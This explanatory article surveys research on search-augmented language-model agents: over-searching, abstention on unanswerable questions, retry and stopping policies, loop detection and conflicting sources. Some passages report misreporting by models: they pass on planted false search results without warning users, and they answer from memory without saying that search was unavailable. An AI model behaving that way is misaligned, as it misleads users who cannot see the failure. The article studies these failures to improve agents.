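HotpotQA questions all have answers. Real users also ask questions that don't, and the right response to those is to abstain, whether by declining to answer, asking for clarification or explaining the problem. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measures how search affects responses to both kinds of question. It defines over-searching as continuing to search after it has stopped improving the results.

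The Apple and Duke University researchers assembled nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for length and subject so that a model couldn't spot the unanswerable ones by their style. Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool, which allowed up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses.

| Type of question | Unanswerable example | Accuracy on answerable questions, without and with search | Correct abstention on unanswerable ones, without and with search |
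|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 40.7%, 60.2% | 65.0%, 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8%, 65.3% | 69.6%, 60.7% |
| Underspecified | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8%, 80.6% | 27.7%, 22.0% |
| All | | 55.5%, 68.8% | 54.7%, 47.7% |

On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.3 points and reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 7.0 points. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally and u is the share of questions that have no answer, search helps overall when 13.3(1 − u) > 7.0u, or when u is below about 66%. The share is probably far lower for most services.

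Much of the average drop in abstention also comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight models together fell from about 53% to 50%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Every model was poor at abstaining on underspecified questions even without search, though the scoring may be harsh there, since someone who asks for the capital of Georgia would probably be happy with "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state".

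Xie and colleagues think search hurts abstention because people mostly write down what they know, so a search about an unanswerable question returns many related pages but few that explain why it has no answer. Models correctly abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents suggested the question was unanswerable, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question was unanswerable. The two abstention rates come from different questions, so some of the gap may arise because questions with such documents are easier to recognise as unanswerable.

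#### What the extra searches cost

The researchers' measure of cost, Tokens Per Correctness, counts everything the model writes, reads and searches for:

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

Tokens Per Correctness = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

The cost per correct response is an agent's total cost divided by its number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. The weights follow typical commercial prices, with each token written counting as 1, each token read as 0.25 and each search as 500. An agent that writes 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once therefore spends 300 + 500 + 500 = 1,300 units. If it is right half the time, each correct response costs 2,600 units on average.

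Search doubled the average from 382 to 765. By the formula, that is about 450 per question, less than the figure for one search, so the models must have skipped searching on many questions. The results therefore apply to models that can decide whether to search, and forced searching might look worse.

Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off. As the limit rose, correct abstention fell and the number of tokens used per correct response kept climbing. Going from low to high reasoning effort nearly tripled o4-mini's token use, while accuracy rose by half a point and abstention fell by about one point. The deep research version of o4-mini used the most tokens per correct response, about 38,900, which was 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini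 used without search.

#### Noisy sources and long conversations

Source quality mainly affected cost. Six models cost 3.6 times as much per correct response when searching noisy web text that excluded Wikipedia as when searching current Wikipedia, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. They seem to have made up for bad results by searching more. Live web search gave the best accuracy on answerable questions (72.3%) and the worst abstention (46.5%), perhaps because the open web contains something that looks like an answer to almost any question.

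Earlier conversation also affects whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that ended in the same question. When all the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less willing to abstain as the conversation grew, and therefore more likely to invent an answer. When none were, abstention held steady or improved slightly. The cost per correct response rose in both cases.

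#### Reducing the damage

Models abstained correctly more often when the researchers told them that abstaining was acceptable, showed them examples of good abstention, or had them judge whether a question was answerable before answering it. Across six models, these changes raised correct abstention from 50% to between 60% and 63%, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points, and reduced the cost per correct response. Adding ten made-up documents per question to the search collection, each indicating that the question had no answer, raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool rarely ranked them highly.

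Xie and colleagues regard these as partial fixes that leave models unable to search rationally, but the results look better from a developer's point of view. With search and a plain instruction that abstaining was allowed, the same six models averaged 70% on answerable questions and 60% on abstention, compared with about 60% and 52% without search. The comparison isn't quite fair because the instruction might also help models that don't search, and the researchers don't report testing that.

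GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers, agreed with human graders 84% of the time, so differences of two or three points are not very reliable. The questions come from existing benchmarks instead of real search logs, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Laboratories' figures with browsing on and off

AI companies rarely publish error rates for the same model with and without search. The fullest comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing report released with the model. Its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* cover benchmarks of long factual answers, two of which appear here. FActScore contains requests for biographies, and LongFact-Concepts contains questions about general topics.

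| Share of claims with errors | Biographies, browsing off | Biographies, browsing on | General topics, browsing off | General topics, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters or more of the errors in biographies, which are full of small details about people a model may have little information on. On general topics it made much less difference, and o4-mini's error rate went up slightly.

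Models make more errors in ordinary use than on these benchmarks. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. There is no matching chart with browsing off, so the number of errors browsing prevented in real conversations is unknown.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), published in March, reports how much the new model reduced errors relative to its predecessors, both with and without web access. On questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects, its error rate was 26.8% lower with web access and 19.7% lower without it. On conversations in which users had reported a factual error, the reductions were 22.5% and 9.6%, respectively. Each figure compares models under the same condition, and the announcement gives no absolute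 error rates, so the figures don't show whether the new model makes fewer errors with the web than without it. For example, if the older models had error rates of 10% with the web and 20% without it, the first pair of reductions would give the new model rates of 7.3% and 16.1%. If the older rates were reversed, the same reductions would leave the new model making more errors with the web than without it.

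OpenAI's later reports don't separate the two conditions. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that cut error rates by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged. Both show newer models getting more accurate, but a developer can't use them to work out how much searching helps.

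*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's published tests of the model's factual recall used no search. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult human-written questions, the model answered 60.1% correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Anthropic's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model scores better by admitting it is unsure than by guessing wrong. The same scoring would suit a search agent, because a confident wrong answer often does more harm than no answer.

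### When to search, by type of question

A stable fact, such as the year of a treaty, doesn't always need a search. The voting rule from the ReAct experiments is a reasonable test. The model answers a few times from memory, and the agent searches if fewer than half the answers agree. The agent should search immediately for questions about obscure people, places or products, where the model's memory is weakest, and for any question where the user needs a source to cite. It should stop searching once it finds a passage that contains the answer, since the Adobe assistant's extra searching came with more unsupported claims.

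A changing fact, such as who runs a company or what something costs, always needs a search, and search brings some of its largest gains on fast-changing questions. Voting across several samples doesn't prevent outdated answers, because all the samples may agree on an answer that was true when training ended. If the search tool is down, the agent should tell the user and not silently answer from memory. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that needs search while search is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of failing to mention the problem was ten times that of GPT-6 Astra.

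When a question has a false premise, the search should be about the premise. A search for how many eggs tigers lay may return pages about other animals' eggs, whereas a search for how tigers reproduce would show that they don't lay eggs. Xie and colleagues didn't test this kind of rewording, but they found that having the model judge whether a question was answerable before replying raised correct abstention by 11 points.

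If a question may not have an answer yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, the agent should search at most once to check. That search is useful because a model relying on memory may not know today's date. If the event hasn't happened, the agent should say so and stop. Searching can't resolve an underspecified question, such as one about "Georgia" that could mean the country or the US state. The agent should ask which one the user meant, or answer for both.

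## Recovering from failed, empty and repeated searches

If the agent from the worked example searches for the elevation range of the American High Plains, the request may time out, return nothing, return pages about the High Plains of Australia, or return a well-written page that gives the wrong range.

Resending the same request often fixes a timeout, because the cause may have passed. It rarely fixes an empty or irrelevant result, because the search engine will usually return the same thing, but a different query might help. Neither kind of retry within a run catches a call that succeeds but returns the wrong page, because the text appears to answer the question and the agent has no reason to try again.

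### Errors that the code can see

Resending a search takes time and money but does no other harm, because a search only reads. Calls that change something are riskier to resend. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied agents whose request to create something, such as a software release, had timed out. The request might have failed, still be running, or have succeeded without the result showing up yet. In the last two cases, resending creates a duplicate unless the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat. A search agent that can also book or post things needs a separate retry rule for those tools.

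If each request independently has a 10% chance of timing out, three tries will all fail only one time in a thousand, but a request with an expired password will fail every time. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set up customer-service and function-calling tasks, some where the original tool still worked after a retry and others where the agent had to switch to a substitute. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a written guide listing the substitutes, how often each fault had cleared up, and when to give up. The guide raised the model's success rate by 18 to 25 points on tasks with timeouts, rate limits, server errors or garbled responses. It raised the rate by only 2.7 points when the tool returned outdated values, and lowered it by 4.6 points when the tool returned factual errors.

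Agents also tend to retry without working out what went wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks, each with a fault that the agent could work around. After the first fault, the most common response was to call the same tool again (44% to 76% of the time, depending on the model), and how often a model did this had little to do with its accuracy. On a subset of 200 tasks, the researchers gave five models a second chance at the tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tool raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points.

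Both gains overstate what a deployed agent would achieve, because the researchers knew which tasks had failed and a deployed agent doesn't. But ordinary code can distinguish a rate limit from a missing page, so a tool can at least report in plain words which one occurred. The near-perfect fault-robustness scores in the Princeton study are weak evidence that models can handle errors, because the models tested rarely encountered one.

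### Searches that find nothing new

Uninformative searches accounted for 23% of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA in 2022. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), Liu, Zhu and two co-authors studied the same problem in much longer attempts. They ran six models as ReAct agents on 830 hard questions. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the relevant ones.

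Depending on the model, 78% to 94% of searches added no new relevant document. Most of these found nothing relevant, and the rest found only documents the agent had already seen. But five of the six agents issued a near-copy of their previous query at most 1.5% of the time, and the weakest, gpt-oss-120b, did so 5.0% of the time. A loop detector that only compares wording would therefore miss nearly all the wasted searches.

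On 366 questions, only some agents retrieved a document containing what they needed to answer correctly. Those agents were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. But longer searches were not more successful. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question and scored 74.1%, while gpt-oss-120b made 33 and scored 38.0%. Wrong attempts ran about two to three times as long as right ones, partly because an agent keeps searching when it hasn't found the answer. The extra length is therefore more a result of failure than a cause of it.

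How an agent should reword a query is less clear. When an agent never found the answer, it usually hadn't found any relevant document either, which suggests it started from a wrong guess. Liu and Zhu recommend dropping the guess and trying a new angle instead of paraphrasing. That seems sensible, but the share of queries that took a new angle did not predict success in their data. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, also found that most rounds of searching contributed little. They report better answers in fewer rounds when a controller tracks whether searches bring in new material and how much of the question the results cover.

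### Wrong results that look right

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how agents respond to well-formed but false search results. They gave 14 models a live search tool and 418 factual questions, and rewrote the search results so that a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. The models gave the planted answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without any tool. Without the tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey named Albert II when given the altered results.

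Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the search attempts in which they went on to give the planted answer. Across search and a similar test with a code-running tool, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false result included a warning to the user.

Instructing six of the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered their adoption of false answers only from 75.4% to 70.0%. The test was harsh because each question had one fixed false answer, so a second search would tend to confirm the first. On the real web, another query may turn up a page that disagrees. Trusting search over memory is also often right when facts change. The results show that an agent can't be relied on to catch a false result by itself, but they probably overstate how often false results get through in ordinary use.

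### Do agents stop when they know a source has failed?

An agent that recognises useless results could stop searching once it has seen enough of them. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this on HotpotQA questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the supporting facts. The agent had eight actions, each of which could be a search, a keyword lookup or an answer. To simulate a failing source, the researchers replaced search results with paragraphs from other questions. The source never failed in one condition and always failed in another. In three more it recovered after one, two or three useless results, and in the last it failed from the third result onwards, so an agent could not do well across the conditions by always quitting immediately or by never quitting.

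Before each new action, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful. The agent never saw this exchange. The researchers could then compare the model's judgments with the agent's actions.

The models labeled a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions, and Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292. The agents usually kept searching until they ran out of actions, so they gave no answer.

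The researchers tested whether agents stop searching because of the evidence they have found or the number of steps they have taken. They compared attempts at the same step whose latest result was useless. In some, every earlier result had also been useless, while in others, an earlier result had been useful. An agent that responds to the evidence should be more likely to stop after only useless results, and an agent that counts steps should be equally likely to stop in both situations. The four open-weight models were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to stop after only useless results. This difference alone doesn't show that the agents ignored the evidence, since an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer. A separate analysis of the three smallest models accounted for this and found that each further useless result still made them no more likely to stop.

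The researchers then tried three fixes. In the first, they told the models how many actions remained and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. In the second, they added a rule to the prompt telling the models to answer after five consecutive useless results. In the third, the code enforced that rule by removing every action except answering. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six conditions.

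| Model | No help | Budget stated | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced by code | Budget stated and rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Stating the budget worked about as well as enforcing the rule, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. But with a stated budget, the three smaller models often answered only when it ran out. On a failing source, between 51% and 79% of their answers came on the eighth and last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer moved to the sixteenth, and the models made roughly twice as many tool calls without getting more questions right. Under the enforced rule, they answered at the same point with either budget.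 A search cap therefore limits the number of tool calls but does not help an agent judge when to stop.

Larger models did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that sometimes stopped on its own based on the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 50.1% to 59.8% with the rule enforced.

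The rule has two weaknesses in practice. Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold of five for sources that recover after at most three failures. When the source recovered after five failures, the rule cut accuracy by about 21 points for Qwen3-8B and about 14 for Qwen3-32B. The rule also forces an answer from memory, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 170 of 284 such answers wrong. The scoring treated wrong answers as no worse than blank ones, but a wrong answer may well be worse for a user who acts on it.

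### DeReAct: separating the checks from the agent

In ReAct, the same model chooses each action and decides when it has finished. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits these jobs among three separately prompted parts. The Brain proposes the next action. The Critic blocks that action before it runs if it has a syntax error or clearly breaks a requirement in the question. After each action, the Context Manager rewrites a short record called STATE and decides whether the evidence is good enough to finish. If it isn't, the agent has to continue, even if the Brain has proposed an answer.

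DeReAct replaces STATE at each step and leaves out the Brain's unverified reasoning, whereas ReAct's context only grows. The Brain also receives its first five steps and its most recent ones, but the other two parts don't.

For GAIA, the web-and-files benchmark from the Princeton study, the Context Manager labels each piece of evidence in STATE:

- CONFIRMED means that the agent opened the source the question asks about and found the answer there.
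- CALCULATED means that the agent derived it from other data.
- APPROXIMATE means a rough estimate.
- INDIRECT means that the agent read a description of the answer elsewhere.

If a question asks what a BBC script says, a fan's transcript is INDIRECT evidence. So is a search snippet that reports the wording of a heading the agent hasn't seen on the page. The Context Manager can mark a requirement as satisfied only with CONFIRMED evidence. This guards well against snippets and guesses, but the labels mostly record how directly the agent reached the source, so a false statement on the right page would still count as CONFIRMED.

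The researchers ran each of GAIA's 165 questions three times with each model as the Brain.

| Brain | ReAct, per-run accuracy | DeReAct, per-run accuracy | ReAct, any-run accuracy | DeReAct, any-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 47.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% |

Only Qwen's per-run gain is clearly larger than chance. Most of the improvement came from the Context Manager, and the Critic alone did little on GAIA. With Opus as the Brain, accuracy barely changed, but the answers were better supported. A separate model that read the attempts found complete evidence in 69.7% of them, compared with 61.3% for ReAct. It found admitted guesses in 15.1%, compared with 21.0% for ReAct.

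The checker has to be good too. When the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as Context Manager for Opus, accuracy fell 3 to 5 points below plain ReAct. Opus's result in the table is from the best of four configurations the researchers tried on these questions, so even its one-point gain may be overstated.

DeReAct also has no defence against loops. The Critic's instructions for GAIA tell it not to reject repeated actions, on the grounds that the agent will learn from experience. With Qwen as the Brain, the Context Manager vetoed 93% of proposed answers, and at least one attempt in 20 ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. The average cost per attempt rose from $0.02 to $3.67 with Qwen and from $1.70 to $4.85 with Opus.

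### A retry policy for a single attempt

The following policy combines these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the limits in the table are starting points for developers to adjust.

| What came back | Response | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, rate limit or server error | Code resends the request after a growing, slightly random delay | Two resends, then another search provider | Engineering practice |
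| Missing page, rejected login or malformed call | Code names the fault, and the model corrects the call or uses another source | One corrected call | Tian and colleagues support naming the fault; the limit is practice |
| No results | Model removes the most restrictive term | Two rewordings | Engineering practice |
| Irrelevant results | Model drops its current guess and searches from a different clue | The stopping test below | Liu and Zhu recommend it but didn't test it |
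| A plausible answer in a snippet | Model opens the page and finds the passage | Once for each fact the answer needs | Partly supported by DeReAct |

When a search provider fails, code should switch to another one automatically rather than leave the choice to the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues where the main search tool always failed and a backup was available, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on only 17% of questions.

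**Loop detection.** The code compares each new query with each earlier one by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Liu and Zhu counted a score of 0.85 or more as a repeat. "High Plains elevation range" and "elevation range of the High Plains" score only 0.67, so the code should first remove words like "of" and "the", which raises the score to 1. When a query matches, the code returns the saved result with a note that the agent has already run this search. It should also flag searches that return only pages the agent has already seen, because matching queries catches so few wasted searches. Developers can measure how well this works with loop escape, a metric from *SciAgentGym* (2026) that equals 1 minus the share of failed actions that the agent immediately repeats and fails again.

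**Stopping.** After each search, the code adds one to a counter if the model found the result useless, and resets the counter if the model found it useful. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support enforcing a limit on this counter in code, but their limit of five is probably too low for long web searches. If 60% of searches find nothing relevant, which is typical of Liu and Zhu's agents, and each search is independent, a 20-search attempt has about a 48% chance of containing five useless results in a row. Developers can set a better limit by using their own logs to find the smallest number that would have cut off very few successful attempts before they found their evidence.

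A separate cap on total searches controls the cost. Liu and Zhu estimate that a cap of 20 would keep 86% to 92% of correct answers. They counted the successful attempts that had found the answer within 20 searches, and assumed that stopping there wouldn't change the agent's answer.

**What to report.** An agent that stops without enough evidence should give the parts it confirmed, with their sources, and name the parts it couldn't. It should say whether the search tool failed or worked but found nothing, because a user may want to try again later after a failure but look elsewhere after an empty result. It should label any answer it adds from memory as such. The code should fill in the searches and errors from its own log, because the models in Yang and colleagues' tests rarely gave a warning unprompted, and asking them to disclose conflicts barely changed how often they passed on false results.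 The layout of such a report is a matter of engineering judgment.

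## Answering when sources disagree

Even when every search succeeds, an agent may find pages that give different answers. It then has to work out why they differ, because an outdated figure and a real dispute require different responses.

### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Question | What the pages gave | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older version of the fact | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | Give the newest figure, with its date |
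| A different scope | Who has the biggest airport? | King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia (by land area), Atlanta (by passengers) | Match the scope the user asked about or, if there was none, give an answer for each |
| An unreliable page | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | April 4, 2017 and May 30, 2017 | Give April 4 and leave the other date out |
| A real dispute | Where did the hot dog originate? | Frankfurt and Vienna | Set out both claims without picking one |

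These examples come from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study of how models should respond to each kind of disagreement. The researchers call a difference of scope "complementary information" and test for it by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. Someone can accept that King Fahd covers the most land and that Atlanta handles the most passengers, but not that the hot dog was invented in both Frankfurt and Vienna.

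Knowing why a page is wrong also helps. *Prison Break* season 5 premiered on April 4 and ended on May 30, so the page that gives May 30 as the release date probably lists the finale by mistake. An agent that notices this can reject the page with much more confidence than one that only counts how many pages give each date.

Some sources only appear to disagree. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles were about different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A page can also mention a different date without answering the question. The *Titanic* set sail on April 10, 1912, and a page saying it anchored off Ireland on April 11 doesn't contradict that.

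### How models responded to each cause

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, with about nine Google results for each. Two annotators labelled the cause of any disagreement and wrote down the correct answer where there was one, and a third reviewed the labels. Five models answered the questions from the pages. Their responses contained the correct answer 87% to 92% of the time, but only 59% to 68% handled the disagreement in a way that suited its cause. An unsuitable response might, for example, present an old count and a new one as rival opinions.

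The researchers then had the model classify the disagreement before answering and, in a separate test, told it the correct cause. The table shows the share of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning.

| Cause | Questions | No help | Model classifies first | Correct cause supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreement | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Different scope | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
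| Older version or unreliable page | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Real dispute | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Classifying first raised this model's overall score from 68.3% to 76.6%. Essentially all of the gain came from real disputes, where the model had tended to give only one side or heavily favour it. On questions with no disagreement, the extra step made answers slightly worse. Supplying the correct cause helped least with old or unreliable pages, perhaps because the model can know that one page is out of date without knowing which one.

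In practice, nobody tells the models why sources disagree, and they identified the cause correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. These are 2024 and 2025 models, so current ones should do better. The scores also depend on a Gemini judge that matched human ratings on 89% of a sample of 100 responses. The researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreements, so the mix of causes is artificial. It is still informative that they found only five cases of misinformation. They attribute the low number to search engines ranking unreliable pages lower.

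### Locating the failure in a wrong answer

A response can suit the disagreement badly and still contain the right fact. To see how often disagreement leads to a wrong answer, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a set of tests named TREK. It covers questions whose answers change over days or weeks, and it sorts the agent's failures into four stages:

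- **Before retrieval:** the agent searches for the wrong thing, such as the wrong year.
- **Retrieval:** the queries are sensible, but no result contains answer-bearing evidence, meaning a passage with what is needed to answer correctly.
- **Distraction:** the model can answer correctly from the answer-bearing evidence alone but goes wrong when other retrieved text is present.
- **Interpretation:** the model gets the answer wrong even from that evidence alone, for example by misreading a table.

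One of the two tests that assign the labels examines the search log. Retrieval succeeded if the results include the pages that support the correct answer. If they don't, a language model checks whether other results contain the same information. If none do, the model assesses whether the queries targeted the right entity, time and fact, to distinguish a retrieval failure from a badly chosen search.

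The other test reruns the model, first with only the correct pages. A wrong answer here means an interpretation failure. If the answer is correct, the model tries again with the original search results plus any correct pages the search had missed. A wrong answer at this stage means distraction. If both reruns succeed and retrieval had worked, the original failure didn't recur.

The two tests are separate, so one wrong answer can have two labels. Two people who reviewed 94 failures agreed closely with the automatic labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). A developer with a set of questions and known answers could run the same tests on their own agent to decide whether to work on its searching or its reading. The tests need the correct pages, so they can't be run on live questions.

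The rerun test tries each condition only once, so some of the distraction in its results is probably ordinary variation between attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time, regardless of which pages it sees, would pass the first rerun and fail the second 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and the test would count that as distraction.

### What search added and where the best agents failed

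The real-world part of TREK has 144 questions: 49 from FreshQA, 31 from InfoDeepSeek and 64 from SealQA. SealQA's writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. The table shows some of the 13 models tested, all set to high reasoning effort if they have that option.

| Model | All questions, no search | All questions, with search | SealQA, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
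| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.8% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 9.4% |

Search helped every model, but the gains varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 30.6 points and had the best SealQA score, 56.2%, while the small open model Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points. Size alone didn't determine the gain. Qwen3.8-27B gained more than GPT-5.4, but Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger than Qwen3.8-27B, gained only 2.1 points. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores will probably go out of date before the pattern does.

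GPT-5.4's accuracy depended heavily on the search tool. It scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search, but only 43.1% with Anthropic's, 41.0% with Tavily's and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo's. It answered 18 fewer questions correctly with DuckDuckGo than without search, so poor search results were evidently replacing correct answers from memory. Qwen3.8-27B, which started with far less knowledge, improved with all four tools.

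Hu and colleagues then labelled the failures of the two best agents. Distraction or interpretation errors were involved in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and 100% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while errors at an earlier stage were involved in 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. Distraction was more common than interpretation errors, although the latter became more frequent on the harder question sets. They conclude that reasoning after retrieval, mainly under distraction, is now the main bottleneck for leading search agents on fast-changing facts.

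That conclusion rests on few cases. The published percentages and significance tests are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, but the two models got 43 and 51 questions wrong according to the answer keys. The missing cases were presumably faulty answer keys, grading mistakes and failures that didn't recur. Of the faulty keys, 76% were wrong because the true answer had changed since they were written. The accuracy figures still use the original keys, so GPT-5.4's 70.1% is probably too low.

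### Studies that blamed something else

The TREK result contradicts two earlier findings, at least on the surface. One is from Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, who sorted 3,131 failed attempts by search agents built on small models. A larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, labelled 52% of them as retriever errors, where a valid query failed to bring back the necessary evidence, and 22% as badly directed searches. Only 13% were reasoning errors, and the remaining 12% were right answers in the wrong format. (The paper's introduction says that failures come from diverse sources with no single dominant cause, so it doesn't push the retrieval conclusion as hard as its own numbers would allow.)

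Much of the difference comes from how the two studies counted failures. Jiao and colleagues gave each failure one label, for the earliest error. If the agent never found the evidence, they didn't test whether it would have been distracted even with that evidence. The TREK tests check this by adding the missing pages and rerunning the agent. The agents also differed greatly. Those in *Doctor-RAG* received five passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so retrieval could easily fail but was unlikely to return several versions of the same fact from different dates.

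Reasoning models can ignore irrelevant documents. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave small models 18 documents, only two of which contained the necessary facts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.5% with only those two documents and averaged 23.3% with all 18. Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning did at least as well with all 18 as with the two, although the paper's appendix reports some loss on one of the two question sets.

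Most of the distracting documents didn't offer a competing answer. For a question about the birthplace of the racing driver Lloyd Dane, one of them described the Minsk Region of Belarus. The models mainly struggled to notice the relevant documents. Without extended reasoning, Ministral-8B scored 29.7% when both relevant documents were near the start of the context and 18.7% when both were in the middle. Telling models which documents to use raised their scores by up to 12 points. A reasoning model might well cope with any amount of unrelated text and still be misled by a recent page that answers a slightly different question.

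The three studies are compatible. Retrieval is the likelier bottleneck for a small model with a limited search tool. Distraction becomes the main problem once search is good enough to find the evidence, and Hu and colleagues labelled failures from the two strongest agents in their test. A developer using a third-party search service shouldn't assume that retrieval is solved, given what happened to GPT-5.4 when it lost its usual tool.

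### Which pages mislead a model

Hu and colleagues also built a controlled version of the 144 questions with fixed sets of pages. They supplied the correct pages together with up to 20 misleading ones of three kinds. For the question of who has won the most Album of the Year Grammys, the misleading pages would look like this:

- **Time:** a page from before February 2024 has two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, tied on four wins.
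- **Relevance:** a 2026 page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists only.
- **Trustworthiness:** the researchers put a 2026 date on the old page about the tie, and in a copy of a correct page they changed the record holder to John Hanes with six wins.

The first two kinds are real web pages. The researchers created the third kind and gave those pages made-up domain names that no careful reader would trust, such as one beginning "totally-real-news". The table shows accuracy when the model answered directly from all the pages.

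| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Plus outdated and wrong-scope pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Plus outdated, wrong-scope and fake pages | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same pages with domain names hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

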